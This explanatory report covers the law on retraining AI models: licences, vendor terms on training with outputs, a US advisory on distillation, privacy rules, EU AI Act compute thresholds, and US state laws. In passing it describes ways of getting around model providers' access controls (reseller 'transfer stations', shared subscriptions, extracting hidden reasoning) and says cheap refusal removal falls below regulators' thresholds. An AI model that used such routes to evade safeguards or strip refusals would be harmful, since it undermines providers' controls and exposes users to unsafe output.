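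The clinic can therefore use its chatbot commercially under Meta's licence, but it takes a legal risk if it leaves the non-commercial examples in. It can't release the merged model under Apache 2.0, because it has no right to drop Meta's conditions. A LoRA adapter published on its own is a harder case, because the file contains none of Llama's original weights and so may not be a copy of Llama, but Meta's naming rule also covers models trained using Llama.

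### Answers written by commercial models

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) give users ownership of the chatbot's answers but forbid using them to "develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same ban. For businesses, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's *Services Agreement* has two exceptions. Customers may train models that mainly classify or organise data, provided they don't distribute or sell them, and they may use the answers to customise OpenAI's own models through its paid services. The first exception would cover a private tool that sorts patients' messages by urgency, but not a published reward model trained on GPT-4o's ratings. The contract would allow that reward model only if it didn't compete with OpenAI.

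Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* likewise give customers ownership of the answers, but only if they comply with the terms, which prohibit training competing models or helping others do so. The help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* permits tools for summarising or categorising text but prohibits general-purpose chatbots and models for open-ended text generation. It also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which is hard to reconcile with the permission, since the obvious way to train a summarising tool is to have it imitate good summaries. If the clinic wanted Claude to write example replies for its own chatbot, it would be wise to ask Anthropic first.

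These terms are contracts, so they bind the people who accepted them. Someone who downloads a public dataset of GPT-4o's answers may never have had an OpenAI account. Even a retrainer with a business account probably doesn't break the agreement by training on such a dataset, because OpenAI's ban covers only answers to prompts from the customer and its own users. The dataset's publisher faces more legal risk, particularly under Anthropic's ban on helping third parties.

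The two companies' contracts also differ in what a breach could cost. Anthropic's terms exclude lost profits and generally cap damages at the fees from the previous 12 months, though Anthropic could still seek a court order to stop the breach. OpenAI's agreement allows claims for indirect losses against customers who break its usage restrictions, and removes the overall cap for wilful misconduct. A company that deliberately trained a competing model on GPT's answers could therefore face a much larger claim. Either company can also suspend the customer's account.

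Ai2 handles the problem with notices on its Tülu 3 pages. It states on the SFT data page that the collection includes output from other companies' models, subject to separate terms, and presents the mix as a research artifact. It adds Google's terms for Gemma and Alibaba's licence for Qwen on the page for the finished models. Ai2 thus warns retrainers, but they must still work out which terms apply to them.

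Licences for open-weight models can also cover their outputs. Under the Gemma terms that Ai2 cites, a model trained on Gemma's answers to behave like Gemma counts as a derivative and carries the same restrictions. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and expressly allowed distillation, and OpenAI released gpt-oss under Apache 2.0. Retrainers can avoid most contract problems by choosing datasets whose answers came from permissively licensed models such as these two. Much of Rufus-Air's SFT data came from such models.

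### The US accusation of distillation

In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) alleges that the companies extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies say the companies bought access through resellers known as "transfer stations", which hid who was using the models and got around regional restrictions. The companies also allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers. The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' development rather than a supplement to it.

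The advisory is an accusation, not a court's finding, and some of its details can't be right as printed. It alleges that DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 by distilling a list of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek later updated V3, which could explain why newer models appear, but they still don't fit the stated period. The list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose licence allows this use. These errors don't show that the main accusation is false, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists as evidence that any particular model was distilled.

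The NSA, CISA and FBI call the technique itself legitimate and useful. They object to how the Chinese companies obtained the answers, which the agencies say violated the American companies' terms of use. Breaking a website's terms is normally grounds for a civil claim and not a crime. Using false identities or getting past a block could also break laws on fraud or computer access, but a prosecutor would have to prove more than a breach of the terms. A company might also claim theft of trade secrets, but it would have to explain how answers it sells to the public can be secret. It would have a stronger case if someone had used a trick to extract the model's hidden reasoning.

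If DeepSeek broke OpenAI's terms, OpenAI's contract claim is against DeepSeek, not against a retrainer such as a clinic that downloaded a dataset of R1's answers. But trade secret law can also apply to people who later acquire the material, if they knew or had reason to know how someone obtained it, so a large company might reasonably ask its lawyers about such datasets.

Retrainers also face the practical risk of using deliberately degraded data. The agencies advise American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, to make the answers less useful for training. A public dataset could include such answers without labelling them.

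### Privacy and copyright in released conversations

Tülu 3's SFT data includes 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with OpenAI's models. Users of the free WildChat service agreed to let researchers publish their conversations. But a user can't consent on behalf of a colleague whose illness they described, or license a newspaper article they pasted in.

Several people may therefore hold rights in one conversation. The user may own the copyright in a long, original prompt, but a short question is unlikely to qualify for copyright. Volunteers and paid annotators usually license or transfer their rights when they join a project. The chatbot's answer may belong to nobody, because the US Copyright Office does not recognise copyright in text that a machine generated from prompts alone. OpenAI and Anthropic seem aware of this, since both transfer only the rights they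 have in the answers, "if any". An answer can still reproduce somebody else's protected text, and a dataset's licence can't grant permission to use that text without the owner's consent.

An open licence doesn't remove privacy obligations either. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), replacing names with codes doesn't make data anonymous if someone could still work out who the people are. The clinic would need a legal basis for training on its patients' messages and would have to meet stricter conditions for health data. It would also need a separate justification for publishing the messages. If a patient later asked the clinic to delete a published conversation, it could remove its own copy but not the copies other people had downloaded.

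The weights can raise the same problem. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together national privacy regulators, concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting that data from it is insignificant. A clinic that publishes an adapter without testing this could be publishing patients' data. The board also expects organisations that use someone else's model to check whether its developer trained it lawfully.

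In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA lets a clinic treat records as de-identified if it removes 18 kinds of identifier and knows of no way to identify the patients from what remains. The clinic can instead have an expert certify that the risk of identifying patients is very small. The law still applies when a commercial model is used to clean or rewrite the dialogues, and OpenAI prohibits business customers from submitting protected health information unless they have signed a separate healthcare agreement.

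### The EU AI Act

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models apply mainly to the developer who first puts a model on the market. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). If training took more than 10²⁵, the law presumes the model poses systemic risk, and its provider must also evaluate and reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft or intrusion.

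Developers of open-source models don't have to prepare the technical documentation that the EU AI Act otherwise requires for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk.

The model's weights, architecture and instructions for use must be public. The licence must also let people use, change and share the model without commercial restrictions, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A model is disqualified if its provider charges for commercial use or collects users' personal data in exchange for access, except for security purposes. Meta's Llama licence probably fails this test because the largest companies need separate permission. Olmo 3, which Ai2 released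 under Apache 2.0, probably passes. Training its largest version took about 10²⁴ operations, well below the threshold for systemic risk.

According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*, a retrainer becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission assumes this if the retraining used more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the retrainer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk.

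The clinic is nowhere near the limit. Using the rule of six operations per parameter per token, and about 15 trillion training tokens for Llama 3.1:

original model = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³, so the limit is 2.4 × 10²³

clinic's SFT = 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10⁸) = 9.6 × 10¹⁸

The clinic could repeat its training 25,000 times before reaching the limit. By the same rule, even Rufus-Air's SFT took about 9.6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a third of the lowest fallback limit, though its reinforcement learning would add to that total.

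According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, those who modify a model become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that their duties then cover only the modification. The threshold for becoming a provider doesn't apply to the original developer, whose later training counts as part of the same model.

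Compute is a poor measure of changes in safety. Removing the refusals from a powerful model increases the risk but takes far less than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so a court could consider more than the one-third threshold. But the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines, so a court is unlikely to stop people from publishing models with their refusals removed.

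The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules, including through fines, on 2 August 2026. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne Université's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, left the articles that set out these duties and the open-source exemption unchanged. It did change other rules that can affect retrainers:

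- Duties for high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as those in employment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A chatbot that gives medical advice may count as a medical device and fall into the second group, even though its maker is not the provider of a general-purpose model.
- If someone turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply information and technical help. The provider can avoid this by clearly specifying that nobody should change the system into a high-risk one.
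- Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. The ban covers systems made for this purpose, and others that can foreseeably do it "without requiring significant technical modification" and lack adequate safeguards.

The last rule matters for open models that can generate images or video. In the law's preamble, the European Union lists data cleaning and refusal training among possible safeguards, and accepts that the right response to misuse depends on how the developer released the system. It is unclear whether removing refusals with a cheap, automated program counts as a "significant technical modification". If it doesn't, releasers may need safeguards that are harder to remove than refusals.

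### US federal and state law

Federal policy has moved away from restricting open weights. Toh and Jain note that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for new models. The order also led to a 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration recommended monitoring open weights instead of restricting them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. That July, in *America's AI Action Plan*, the White House left the choice between open and closed release to developers and called on the government to support open models.

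The distillation advisory doesn't reverse this policy. Its three immediate recommendations are for American companies to detect suspicious use, alter their responses to it and share intelligence. These measures protect closed models from copying and don't restrict what anyone may publish. General laws still apply to retrainers. For example, a company could face a claim for deceiving consumers if it advertises its chatbot as safe after retraining has removed many of the chatbot's refusals.

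California has gone further than the federal government. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers who use more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model, whether or not they publish the weights. They must report serious incidents and must publish safety information when they release a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The operations count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, but a small retrainer doesn't have to add the original developer's compute to its own. The clinic's run uses about one ten-millionth of the threshold. New York's similar law, the RAISE Act, is due to take effect in January 2027.

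A less prominent California law, AB 2013, is more likely to affect ordinary retrainers. It requires developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted material. The law has no compute threshold, and retraining or fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works. A publisher that offers the public a retrained chatbot for a small language could therefore have to describe its data. The law does not cover a tool made only for a hospital's own medical staff.

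State AI laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them, so a retrainer should check a law's current status before relying on it.

### Whether data and code get different treatment

Some rules treat weights differently from the rest of a pipeline. Training code and datasets are not models, so a group that publishes only code and data has none of the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. The Act requires companies that supply parts for a high-risk system to agree in writing to help the system's provider. The Omnibus keeps an exception to this requirement for tools and components published under an open-source licence, but general-purpose models don't qualify for it.

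In January 2025, the US Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models but exempted published weights. In May, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

These rules give developers little reward for publishing training data alongside the weights. The AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't require them to publish the data, and a developer that publishes every example still has to provide the official summary. Publishing can also increase legal risk, because authors and patients can search the dataset for their own words, while a developer that keeps its data private is harder to sue.
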